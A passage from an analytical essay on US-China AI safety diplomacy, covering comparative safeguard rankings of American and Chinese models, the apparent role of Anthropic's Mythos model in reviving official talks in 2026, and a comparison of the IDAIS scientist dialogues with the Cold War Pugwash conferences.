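The safeguards on Chinese models remain weaker than those on the leading American ones. FAR.AI, an American research group cited by Labenz, found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were the hardest to trick into harmful answers, followed by Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and then Chinese models. Concordia AI's comparison of 47 models gave a similar ranking. Labenz argues that much of the gap between the two countries would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic sponsored the episode,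 but the test results come from other organisations.

In May 2026 Concordia AI, which monitors Chinese and Western models, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. This counts against the view that the scientists' statements changed what companies do, because the scientists' first four meetings emphasised loss of control. Misuse, on which companies have made more progress, can embarrass them or break the law as soon as they release a model.

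### Did Mythos restart the official talks?

Anthropic's Mythos model explains the timing of the official talks better than the unofficial meetings do, because those meetings continued during Trump's first year back in office without reviving the talks. Gewirtz recalled that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety.

By mid-May 2026, about a month after Anthropic began briefing people on Mythos, the American and Chinese governments were both signalling that Trump and Xi would discuss AI. Gewirtz tied the change on the American side directly to the model. Bessent also brought up Mythos when he said the talks would happen, so the evidence for this link doesn't come only from Gewirtz, a former Biden official who might be expected to give Trump's team little credit.

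Mythos is a weaker explanation for what Beijing did. Sheehan had the impression that the Americans had put AI on the agenda, and his contacts disagreed about how Chinese officials had reacted to the model. Some described it as one more hacking problem, while others said officials were shaken. Chinese experts had already asked for cooperation in January and February, so China may have been willing to talk before Mythos appeared. In that case, the model mainly removed American reluctance.

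Mythos also can't explain the Geneva talks of 2024, and it didn't provide an agenda. The scientists in Venice proposed incident reporting between national safety authorities two years before Washington and Beijing agreed to create an incident channel. Officials could have taken the idea from Cold War hotlines instead, but the unofficial talks may have influenced what the governments agreed to more than when they agreed.

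### What the Pugwash conferences achieved

Supporters of IDAIS often compare it with the Cold War's Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Gardels edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the IDAIS scientists in Venice, so his account is a friendly one.

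In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested using sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, so that fewer foreign inspectors would have to visit. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea that December in a letter to President John F. Kennedy, offering three such stations on Soviet territory.

But the two governments still couldn't agree on the number of inspections. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so it didn't need the stations. The Cuban missile crisis, which happened between the Pugwash meeting and Khrushchev's letter, also gave both leaders a much stronger reason to want an agreement. Mythos may have had a similar but smaller effect in 2026.

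The ABM Treaty took longer. At a Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in 1964, American scientists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument when American officials made it in 1967, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits contacts between scientists with helping to change Soviet thinking, although Soviet leaders also had reason to fear an expensive competition with American technology.

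By this standard, it is too early to call IDAIS a failure. Pugwash first met six years before the test ban and 15 years before the ABM Treaty, whereas IDAIS first met in October 2023. But AI developers release new frontier models every few months, so an agreement that took 15 years might come too late to help.

The comparison with Pugwash is weaker in other ways. A seismometer can detect a large nuclear explosion from another continent, but no instrument can reliably detect from abroad that a company has trained a dangerous model. Many Pugwash scientists had worked on nuclear weapons. The IDAIS scientists know the principles of AI very well, but most don't work at the companies that build the newest models. Gardels thinks this independence gives them moral authority, but it also means they may learn about a model's dangerous ability only after the company does.

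Nuclear weapons belonged to governments, so Khrushchev could offer Kennedy the seismic stations without asking a company. But private companies build most frontier AI, so a Chinese scientist who wants outside testing of every frontier model has to persuade either the regulator to require it or about ten competing developers to accept it.
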